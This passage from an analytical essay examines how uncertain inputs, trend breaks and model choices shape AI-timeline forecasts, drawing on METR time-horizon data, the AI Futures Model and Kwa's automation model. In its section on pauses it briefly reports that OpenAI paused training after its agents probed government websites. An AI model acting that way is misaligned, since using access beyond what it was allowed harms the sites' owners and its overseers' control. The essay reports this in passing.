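A forecaster can often avoid the problem by making the common cause an input. Suppose investment is equally likely to be high or low, and compute and software growth each have an 85% chance of being fast if it is high and a 15% chance if it is low. If nothing else connects the two growth rates, their correlation is about 0.5.

The average wait is then 5.6 years with high investment and 9.1 years with low investment, which gives investment a first-order index of 0.27. The other inputs are the gap and the two chances of turning investment into fast growth. Because all the inputs are independent, the ordinary Sobol indices work again. The model can also estimate the effect of a fall in investment, which a correlation coefficient alone can't. However, this approach requires finding out how strongly each growth rate responds to investment.

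When the correlation comes from estimation, the forecaster can draw the sum of c and s, which the data determine fairly well, and then the share of it that comes from compute, instead of drawing c and s separately. In the example, this share affects the wait only once compute growth slows. With G at 6 and total growth at 0.9, the wait is 6.7 years. Halving compute growth lengthens it to 9.2 years if compute had supplied 0.5 of the 0.9, and to 10.9 years if it had supplied 0.7.

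Both figures assume that software keeps improving at its old pace when compute slows. If software growth also halved, the wait would double to 13.3 years. How much software progress depends on compute therefore matters for more than statistical reasons.

### Does software progress need compute growth?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether improvements in training methods help equally at every scale. By an earlier estimate, language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error.

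Most of the improvements individually saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total below a factor of 100 at small scales.

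Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that trained networks of different sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If that trend holds up to the training budgets of 2023, the Transformer would need 352 times less. A better balance between network size and the amount of training text multiplies that saving by 3.7, and improvements that work at any scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, roughly half the total that Tadepalli cited from these experiments. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and the better balance, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

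A company that had kept its training runs small would therefore have seen much slower software progress than the leading developers did. Part of what forecasters record as software growth comes from compute growth. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same scale stays constant at twofold.

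The size of the effect is uncertain because the test networks had at most 29 million parameters and the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers is 25% larger or smaller. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found that changes in how performance scales with size had contributed very little.

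That result comes from fitting a statistical model to past systems. Compute rose steadily over time, which makes it hard to tell a method that improves with scale from one that is just newer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a critic has argued that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could cut the estimated gain about tenfold. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that scale matters, although they don't establish how much.

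Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding and work out an extreme version of it. Forecasters usually assume that capability is A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The extreme version replaces this with min(A, T) · T. If A and T are both 1,000, raising A to a million multiplies capability by 1,000 under the usual assumption, but adds nothing under the alternative until compute grows too. Under the alternative, a drop in compute growth would eventually stall software progress as well.

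They also offer a less pessimistic reading. Researchers may have developed methods that pay off at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them. The past link between compute and software growth would then exaggerate how much a compute freeze would slow software growth. Nobody can check this against the historical record, because compute at the leading developers has grown throughout the period.

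Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown directly. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves according to Jones's research equation, with compute for experiments as the only research effort. After a while, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as that compute, where λ/β is again the returns to research effort. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, then

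horizon growth = e · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. In OpenAI's own projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because AI would reach them after the slowdown has begun. The baseline assumes the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, which is slower than METR's recent measurements, so these dates are probably too late.

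Comparing systems within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families tests the model, because systems in each family share training methods but differ in compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The fit was worse for the largest systems. If this reflects diminishing returns, the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

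This test supports only part of the argument. Training methods are the same within each family, so it can't show whether software progress depends on experiment compute. That link is an assumption, and it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If human researchers also contribute to software progress, Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimate that halving compute growth while staff growth continues would cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. If automated researchers could replace much of the experiment compute, they would weaken the link far more.

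### How AI models draw their inputs

A link between two inputs can move the central forecast as well as the ranking. Davidson's simulation includes at least one such link. The gap between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them can't be larger than the distance from today's systems to full automation, so a low requirement for AGI rules out a wide gap. This lowers the median gap in the simulation from his best guess of 4 factors of ten to about 3.3, and shortens the median time between the two milestones from 5 years to 4.

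Changing one input at a time in such a model can also mislead us about the world. For example, widening the gap alone makes AGI arrive earlier in Davidson's model. But the gap might be wide because the later tasks involve serious bottlenecks, which could also make partial automation less useful for research. A forecaster who changed both inputs might find that AGI arrives later.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa draws all the stated inputs independently, so some combinations conflict with his own view of the recent past. One such combination pairs the highest share of research tasks automated in January 2026, 50%, with the slowest automation, a 1/v of 4.2. At the growth rates the model assumes for that month, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so AI would already have automated about 35% of tasks a year earlier. Kwa assumed at most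 20% in his argument for using uplift. A 50% share in January 2026 is consistent with that assumption only if 1/v is below about 1.9.

Kwa's fixed paths for compute and human labor also keep uncertainty about the investment behind them out of the ranking.

In the AI Futures Model, the horizon's present doubling time and the difficulty factor d are a similar pair, since METR's measurements are evidence about both. Someone who sees a steady trend since 2019 would combine d = 1 with a doubling time of about seven months. Someone who sees an accelerating trend might combine d = 0.9 with four months. Starting from one hour, the earlier formula gives 7.0 years to a two-year horizon in the first case and 2.4 years in the second. Swapping the two doubling times gives about 4 years in both cases. A simulation that drew the two inputs independently would include many of these mixed cases and make the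 forecast look more certain than the evidence justifies.

Forecasters could find such conflicts by comparing what each draw implies for the last few years with the record, and could then give less weight to draws that contradict it. Srikrishnan and colleagues calibrated their climate-economy model to past data in a similar way. This weighting usually makes previously independent inputs correlated, so the analyst would then need Shapley effects, or full and independent indices, to rank them.

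## What happens to a ranking when the trends themselves change?

Checking a forecast's inputs against the last few years helps only if the coming years are similar. Technological growth can change in several ways, and each affects how fast forecast errors grow and which driver causes them.

Let y be the logarithm of some measure of AI capability, and let μ be its average yearly growth. In the simplest case, y follows a straight line and noise pushes each year's measurement off it:

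y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

A bad year leaves no trace, because the next measurement starts again from the line. But if each year builds on the level that the previous year reached, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

and a bad year lowers every later value. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, where μ is the drift. Yearly growth varies at random, but its long-run average stays the same. The average can also wander, if μ itself takes a small random step every year. The variance that this adds to a forecast grows roughly with the cube of the distance ahead.

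A sudden break is a single jump in μ, for example after developers find a better way to train models. Growth can also accelerate because a higher y raises μ, as happens when better AI speeds up AI research. A straight-line forecast then always underestimates growth, and by more each year.

Two fast years after four slow ones may be luck, a drifting average, a break in the trend or the start of a lasting acceleration. Each implies a very different next decade, and a series this short is not enough to tell which is happening.

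### Why the ranking depends on the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how forecast errors grow for a random walk with drift. They tested the result on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer.

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes and takes their average as the drift. If the yearly noise has variance K², this average has an error variance of K²/m. A forecast h years ahead multiplies the error by h, and so its variance by h². Meanwhile h new shocks arrive, each with variance K². The new shocks have nothing to do with the old error, so the variances add:

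forecast variance = K² · (h + h²/m)

Dividing the second term by the total gives the share that comes from not knowing the drift, which is h/(m + h):

| Years ahead | Drift's share with 5 years of data | Drift's share with 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% |
| 10 | 67% | 38% |
| 20 | 80% | 56% |

With five years of data, uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for one sixth of the variance in a one-year forecast and half in a five-year forecast. In general, it contributes more variance than the noise does once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

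Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each past year, using only the five most recent changes at that point. They made 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk would produce. Good and bad years tend to cluster, and the errors matched the model's predictions once it allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next.

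Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some records but judged them too small and rare to ruin the forecasts. Their selection of technologies makes this somewhat optimistic. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. Fast-improving technologies also had rates of improvement that varied more from year to year. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by an average of 57% a year, but the noise was about as large as the trend, and AI may be similarly erratic.

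The horizon matters even when every growth rate stays fixed. In the example T = G / (c + s), take as the outcome how many factors of ten still separate AI from the requirement after h years, which is G − h(c + s). A negative result means that AI has already passed it. With the original independent drivers, the variance is 4 from the gap, 0.01h² from compute growth and 0.04h² from software growth:

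| Years ahead | Gap G | Software growth s | Compute growth c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 20 | 17% | 67% | 17% |

The gap matters most at five years, ties with software growth at ten, and matters far less than software growth at twenty. This is because an error in a growth rate affects the forecast more each year, while the effect of an error in the gap stays the same size.

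### One series, three doubling times

METR's time horizons are the best-known trend in AI forecasting, and their estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date of the fit. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it published a doubling time for each of three starting dates. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate for the horizon to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work), which is 7.0 doublings.

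| Fit begins in | Doubling time (days) | Wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 | 617 |
| 2023 | 131 | 911 |
| 2019 | 196 | 1,369 |

METR's confidence interval for the 2023 fit is 107 to 161 days, which gives a wait of 745 to 1,121 days. The wait varies by 752 days across the three starting dates, twice the 376-day range from the interval. METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and test runs, so it reflects how much the answer depends on them, but not the uncertainty about which years are the best guide to the future.

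The measured trend also depends on which tasks are used. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

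In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. METR also tested other analysis choices. Excluding public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because that model did very well on a handful of public research tasks.

Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the estimated success rate on long tasks.

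These problems can be compared by their effect on the wait. The last three rows assume a doubling time of 131 days:

| What varies | Change in the wait (days) |
|---|---|
| First year of the fit, 2019 to 2024 | 752 |
| Doubling time since 2023, across METR's interval | 376 |
| Present horizon, up or down by a factor of two | 262 |
| Public tasks left out, for Opus 4.6 | 97 |
| A present horizon 20% lower | 42 |

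METR considers the choice of tasks the main uncertainty in its measurements, often a factor of two in either direction. For this forecast, the choice of starting year matters nearly three times as much. An error that changed every model's horizon by the same proportion would not change the doubling time, but most of these measurement errors affect the strongest models most, so they also change the doubling time.

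The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used until the summer of 2026. Using a later METR results file that includes models up to April 2026, the writer Dror Poleg reports doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole record. The new models had therefore changed each figure very little, and the gap between them remained.

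Part of the acceleration could come from the time-horizon scale. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI systems improved steadily, their measured horizons would grow faster between 3 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

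This can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, have horizons of 60 and 320 minutes. Both horizons are beyond the easy stretch, yet the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between the two releases.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and concluded that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. For instance, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Forecasters now have to decide which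 kind of task to extrapolate from, as well as which years.

### A break, a step or an acceleration?

Epoch AI finds a break in its capabilities index in April 2024, after which the best score grew 90% faster than before. It finds a similar break in METR's time horizons six months later, but there growth sped up by only 40%. Both breaks roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

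Chance is a less likely explanation when two measures speed up in the same year. The size of the break is less certain, because choosing the date that best divides a series tends to exaggerate the difference between its two parts. Whether the faster pace will last also depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, attributes the pace to the expansion of reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo does, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the 2024 break was a temporary boost, and a trend fitted to data from 2024 onward extrapolates that boost indefinitely.

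So far, evidence from one leading developer suggests that progress has sped up instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an eleven-week examination of the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of the speedup is about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make ordinary growth afterward look like a break in the trend. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

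Some people thought capability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, while the growth rate stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could support this view, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A doubled growth rate and a one-time jump may look the same at first, but they have very different effects on a forecast. In the example, suppose the gap is 6 factors of ten and growth closes 0.9 of them a year. After one year, a doubled growth rate would have closed 1.8, and so would ordinary growth plus a one-time jump of 0.9. The remaining 4.2 would then take 2.3 years if growth has doubled and 4.7 years if it hasn't.

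If growth has doubled, whether it keeps rising depends on why. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez goes through the explanations METR considered. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But METR is very unsure of that number, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders mostly have to take the estimate on trust.

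If AI is the cause, growth could be self-reinforcing and keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding also changes the ranking. If the growth rate starts at 0.9 and doubles every year, a gap of 6 takes 2.5 years to close instead of 6.7. A gap of 4 takes 2.0 years and a gap of 8 takes 2.8, a difference of less than a year, compared with 4.4 years under steady growth. The speed of the acceleration now matters more than the size of the gap. If the growth rate takes two years to double instead of one, a gap of 6 takes 3.5 years to close.

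One year of doubled progress can't establish compounding, however, because a single break in the trend could also produce it. Forecasters would need to see the rate rise again to distinguish the two. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but that comparison ended in March 2025, before the period in dispute.

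In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks are the right series to use. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal research work, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months at one company are a weak basis for a trend, but these data are closer than benchmarks to the work that forecasts of automated research are meant to predict. A break in the benchmark trend may not come with a similar break in useful work, and a model that treats the two as interchangeable will predict automation too early.

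### Forecasts made from old data

The data behind a forecast can become outdated quickly. In under three years, newer data moved the AGI date in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A large revision is less surprising in a forecast this far ahead. If the growth rates came from ten years of data, the estimated drift accounts for 63% of the variance of a 17-year forecast under the formula h/(m + h). The formula does not include the feedback in Davidson's model, which would further magnify an error in the growth rates.

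When the forecast date changes, the old ranking becomes outdated too. In the example, software growth accounts for 63% of the variance and the gap for only 22% when the forecast date is 17 years away. When it is five years away, the gap accounts for 76%. Someone who still used a 2023 ranking after the update might therefore study growth rates when learning about the requirement had become more useful. The update could also have narrowed the uncertainty in growth rates, which would favor studying the requirement even more.

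### Pauses and supply limits

Breaks in a trend can also slow progress. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. The company paused training of its latest models again in September, this time until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

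A pause may delay the forecast date by no more than its own length, and by less if the company keeps buying chips or developing methods in the meantime. The larger risk is that forecasters will later extrapolate from the slower year. If progress stops for three months, growth over that year is a quarter lower, at 0.675 instead of 0.9. A forecaster who extrapolates from that year would expect a gap of 6 to take 8.9 years to close instead of the 6.7 it takes at the normal rate, so a three-month pause adds more than two years to the forecast.

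Ignoring pauses is also risky, because they may become a regular part of the trend. Companies pause when their systems become capable enough to cause serious incidents, so faster progress could bring more pauses, which would partly offset the feedback from automated research. A simulation that draws pauses independently of capability leaves out this effect.

Limits on supply have a longer effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as things that could slow input growth. In his February note for METR, Kwa describes a "wall" as several failures at once: compute and labor growth slow around 2030, nobody finds a new architecture, and companies run out of useful ways to spend resources. He thinks scaling up one or two new kinds of training could keep progress going, as it has before.

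The date of a slowdown matters only in runs where AI has not already met the requirement by then. In the example, with a gap of 6, software growth of 0.4 and compute growth of 0.5, the wait is 6.7 years. It rises to 8.1 years if compute growth halves after three years, but only to 6.9 if it halves after six. With a gap of 2, AI meets the requirement in 2.2 years, so neither slowdown has any effect. The date of a slowdown can therefore rank low across all runs and still be the main driver of late arrivals.

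Infobae reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic of major limits from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding, having changed its view of the possible limits several times during the assessment. Because the finding covers only 12 months, it is also not evidence for or against a slowdown around 2030.

### Including trend changes in the analysis

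The easiest improvement is to treat the fitting window as an input, drawing its starting year at random along with everything else. In the earlier example of the wait for a longer METR horizon, suppose the required horizon is now equally likely to be 2,000 or 32,000 hours (one or sixteen years of work). If the doubling time is equally likely to be 107 or 161 days, the ends of METR's interval, the required horizon accounts for 54% of the variance and the doubling time for 44%. If the doubling time is instead equally likely to be 89 or 196 days, the estimates from the shortest and longest windows, it accounts for 72% and the required horizon for 25%. The top driver changes because only the second analysis includes the choice of window.

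The weights for the windows still need a justification. Equal weights imply that 2019 is as good a starting point as 2024. A forecaster who is sure that reinforcement learning permanently changed the trend should disagree. Stating the weights at least lets others see how much depends on them.

In a regime-switching model, the trend can change more than once. Growth is always in one of a few states, such as fast, slow or paused, and has a set probability of moving between them each year, so each simulated future has its own breaks. Suppose growth in the example has a 10% chance at the start of each year of halving permanently. The chance of this happening is 19% within two years and 52% within seven. With a gap of 6, this possibility raises the average wait from 6.7 to 8.8 years. A possible break therefore matters much more to a ten-year forecast than to a two-year one.

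AI's record contains perhaps one or two trend breaks, too few to measure how often they occur, so the switching probabilities would come mainly from judgment. That is still better than implicitly setting them to zero, provided the analyst also varies them in the sensitivity analysis.

Analysts should also recalculate the indices for each forecast year, as Fontana and colleagues did for emissions. The yes-or-no version of an AI forecast suits this well, with one question for each year. Readers planning for 2028 could then use a different ranking from readers planning for 2040.

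### What backtests can settle

A backtest applies a forecasting method to an earlier date, using only the data available then, and compares the result with what happened. When Farmer and Lafond used backtests to compare 4-, 8-, 12- and 16-year windows of past data, the errors shrank as the window grew, about as much as they would if growth rates were constant. For a typical technology, forecasters should therefore be reluctant to discard old data.

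One small test using METR's series favors the shorter window. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and noted that growth since 2024 might be faster, doubling every three to five months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the seven-month trend predicts a horizon of 146 minutes nine months later, and a four-month trend predicts 285. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. This is only one comparison, against Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts, but their rule holds only when growth rates are roughly stable. Evidence that AI's growth rate has changed is therefore a reason to give recent data extra weight.

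Models of automated research are harder to test. Kwa's model is mainly about the effects of automation, which was minimal before 2025, so reproducing those earlier years would confirm only its assumptions about ordinary compute and software growth. A forecaster can still test those assumptions separately to see whether their ranges are too narrow.

The link between capability and automation can be tested only on data that are now beginning to appear. A model of that link can be checked against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is an acceleration of about 1.9 times in a year, most of it from AI. Publishing predictions of the next such measurement before it arrives would be a fairer test than fitting a model to this one afterward.

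## Does a ranking survive a change of model or of input ranges?

Every sensitivity index depends on the equations and input distributions used to compute it. Forecasters may need years of data to learn whether either was right. In the meantime, they can check how easily the ranking of drivers changes with different equations or input ranges.

### When the equations change

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and a model that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. The AI must match a company that has 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best coder and working 30 times as fast. With Lifland's median inputs, the model forecast January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially.

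The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December, gives December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the shift in the median for full coding automation at roughly three to five years and attributes more of it to better modeling than to new evidence. The five-year difference from the superexponential version breaks down like this:

| Change | Approximate delay (years) |
|---|---|
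| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 |
| Software progress also requires compute for experiments | 1 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 |

Changes to how the model represents research account for three of the five years. The forecasters attribute only 0.6 years to a specific measurement, the slower-than-expected growth of time horizons at 80% success.

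Much of the two-year delay comes from diminishing returns, which the old model mistakenly left out. In that model, if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the boost lasted. Under Jones's research equation, the same boost would speed up software progress less and less as improvements got harder to find.

In the example T = G / (c + s), a gap of 6, compute growth of 0.5 and software growth of 0.4 give a wait of 6.7 years. Suppose AI doubles research effort from today. Under the old assumption, software growth rises to 0.8 and the wait falls to 4.6 years. Under Jones's equation with λ and β both equal to 1, software ends up twice as efficient as it would have been and then grows at its old rate. That takes only an extra 0.3 off the gap, so the wait is 6.3 years. An analyst who doesn't know whether AI will double research effort or leave it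 unchanged would find a swing of 2.1 years with the old equation and 0.3 with the new one. The input drops down the ranking because the equation changed, although the analyst is just as uncertain about it as before.

The forecasters handle part of this structural uncertainty outside the model. Lifland sets his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. A sensitivity analysis of the model can't rank that adjustment, because it isn't an input. For progress after coding is automated, Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to build the model currently matter more than evidence about its inputs.

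### A curve that fixes the answer

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the AI 2027 model. One of the main objections was that the assumed shape of the time-horizon curve largely determined the result. The model gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings will take no more than 45 months in total.

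This curve reaches ten years of work in about 37 months from a 15-minute horizon, and in about 45 months from a 15-nanosecond one. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only eight months, while on an exponential curve it would add more than 13 years. These figures leave out AI's help with research, which the model adds separately. The original model also held the 10% figure fixed, so a sensitivity analysis of its inputs would have left out one of its most influential assumptions.

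The choice of curve could not be justified from the data. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted closely. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, concedes "important limitations and a few outright errors". Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still rejected most of the critique. Lifland agreed that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also argued that acceleration is more likely at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks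 to ten-day tasks. He said his updated model gave a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 even without built-in acceleration.

titotal wanted the model's structure to have either strong theoretical support or a good fit to past data. The forecasters answered that this standard would force them to leave out important factors for which no data exist yet. They have a point, since leaving out acceleration amounts to assuming that there is none. But if the choice of curve is arbitrary, the forecast should include several curves, and Lifland's update at least let the 10% figure vary.

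### Two models with similar dates and different rankings

The ranking of inputs differs between Kwa's eight-input model and the larger AI Futures Model, although their dates are similar. Kwa's model gives 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, and the AI Futures Model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder. In his note for METR, Kwa concludes that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, which may be true of the date. But the difficulty factor d has the largest effect in the AI Futures Model, while diminishing returns and the slowness of automation matter most in Kwa's.

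Kwa left out time horizons because he thinks they are too poorly defined for anyone to pin down d, so d has no rank in his model. The model still needs a value for how much effective compute must grow before AI can do the work, which d had helped to determine. In Kwa's model, the slowness of automation sets this growth instead, at 3.0 to 8.4 orders of magnitude.

The larger model gives a similar range. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumes for January 2026, and the next doubling of the horizon takes 5.5 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a two-year horizon then takes 3.7 factors of ten of effective compute if d is 0.9, and going to a 130-year horizon takes 9.2 if d is 1. The two models measure from different starting points to different milestones, so the close match is partly luck. But both have a wide range for the example's gap G, and they express it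 through different inputs, so comparing the names at the top of the two rankings would hide the similarity.

Some of the uncertainty is also in the choice of equations, which Kwa's sensitivity test doesn't cover. His automation curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The larger model's curve for coding approaches 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, so that AI can automate all coding at a finite level of effective compute. If both curves were equally steep, with 1/v at 2.85, going from half of the tasks to all of them under the 105% ceiling would take 3.8 factors of ten in effective compute. Under Kwa's curve, going from half to just 99% would take 5.7. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that difference is about 1.7 years.

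### When one range gets wider

The ranking can also change while the equations stay the same. In the example, compute growth is either 0.4 or 0.6 and ranks last. Suppose a forecaster keeps the average at 0.5 but becomes less sure of it. These are the first-order indices:

| Compute growth | Gap G | Software growth s | Compute growth c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.589 | 0.276 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.428 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
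| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.287 | 0.204 | 0.358 |

Compute growth moves from last place to first when it is given the widest range, 1.6-fold to 6.3-fold a year. That range is not absurd for someone who thinks investment could either collapse or surge.

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, propose a strict rule for such cases. An input is robustly first only if its lowest index across the candidate distributions is higher than every other input's highest index. The gap passes under the two narrower ranges for compute growth, where its lowest index is 0.428 and no other input exceeds 0.276. It fails when the widest range is included, because its lowest index drops to 0.287 and another input reaches 0.358.

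They tested the rule on the 2007 version of DICE, with eight uncertain inputs and warming by 2100 as the outcome. They began with Nordhaus's distributions. They then halved the standard deviation of each input or raised it by a fifth, first one input at a time and then all together, which gave 19 sets of distributions. Climate sensitivity ranked first in all 19. The cost of a carbon-free replacement for fossil fuels ranked second in 16 sets, and the eventual size of the world's population ranked second in the other three. The three lowest-ranked inputs kept the same ranks in every set.

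This is reassuring about climate sensitivity, but the test covers only modest changes to one economist's ranges. Nordhaus called his distributions judgmental and said that other researchers would choose differently. Productivity growth ranked seventh of eight in every set, although it was the leading driver in most of Gillingham and colleagues' results. Nordhaus gave it a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points a year, while economists' answers in the later survey implied 1.12. The two studies define productivity differently and consider different outcomes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, raising 0.4 by a fifth gives only 0.48, which is far below the survey's figure.

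Results from other fields are less reassuring. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a test of the crop model WARM in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which inputs mattered most in 22% of cases.

### Testing the ranges without new runs

Analysts can often test other distributions without running the model again, by giving more weight to the existing runs that the new distribution makes more likely. If a forecaster becomes 90% sure that the gap in the original example is 8, each run with a gap of 8 gets nine times the weight of each run with a gap of 4. The gap's index then falls from 0.59 to 0.26, and software growth ranks first at 0.54.

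Borgonovo and colleagues tried reweighting on the Ishigami function with 10,000 runs. Replacing the uniform distributions with bell curves raised the estimated index of X2 from 0.45 to 0.83. But reweighting can't show what happens at values the runs don't cover, such as compute growth of 0.2 when every run used 0.4 or 0.6. The original sample should therefore cover the widest range anyone might defend.

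Hart and Gremaud developed a way to search near the original distribution for the one that changes a chosen total-order index most, so the analyst doesn't have to think of alternatives. A regression tree divides the input space into boxes, and the method estimates whether making each box's runs more likely would raise or lower the index. It then shifts probability among the boxes to change the index as much as possible, and recalculates all the indices from the existing runs. The analyst can enlarge the shift until the sampling error grows too much. In their examples, Hart and Gremaud used a limit of 1.5 times the original error. Because the method changes the joint distribution, it can also reveal some effects of correlations that the analyst ignored.

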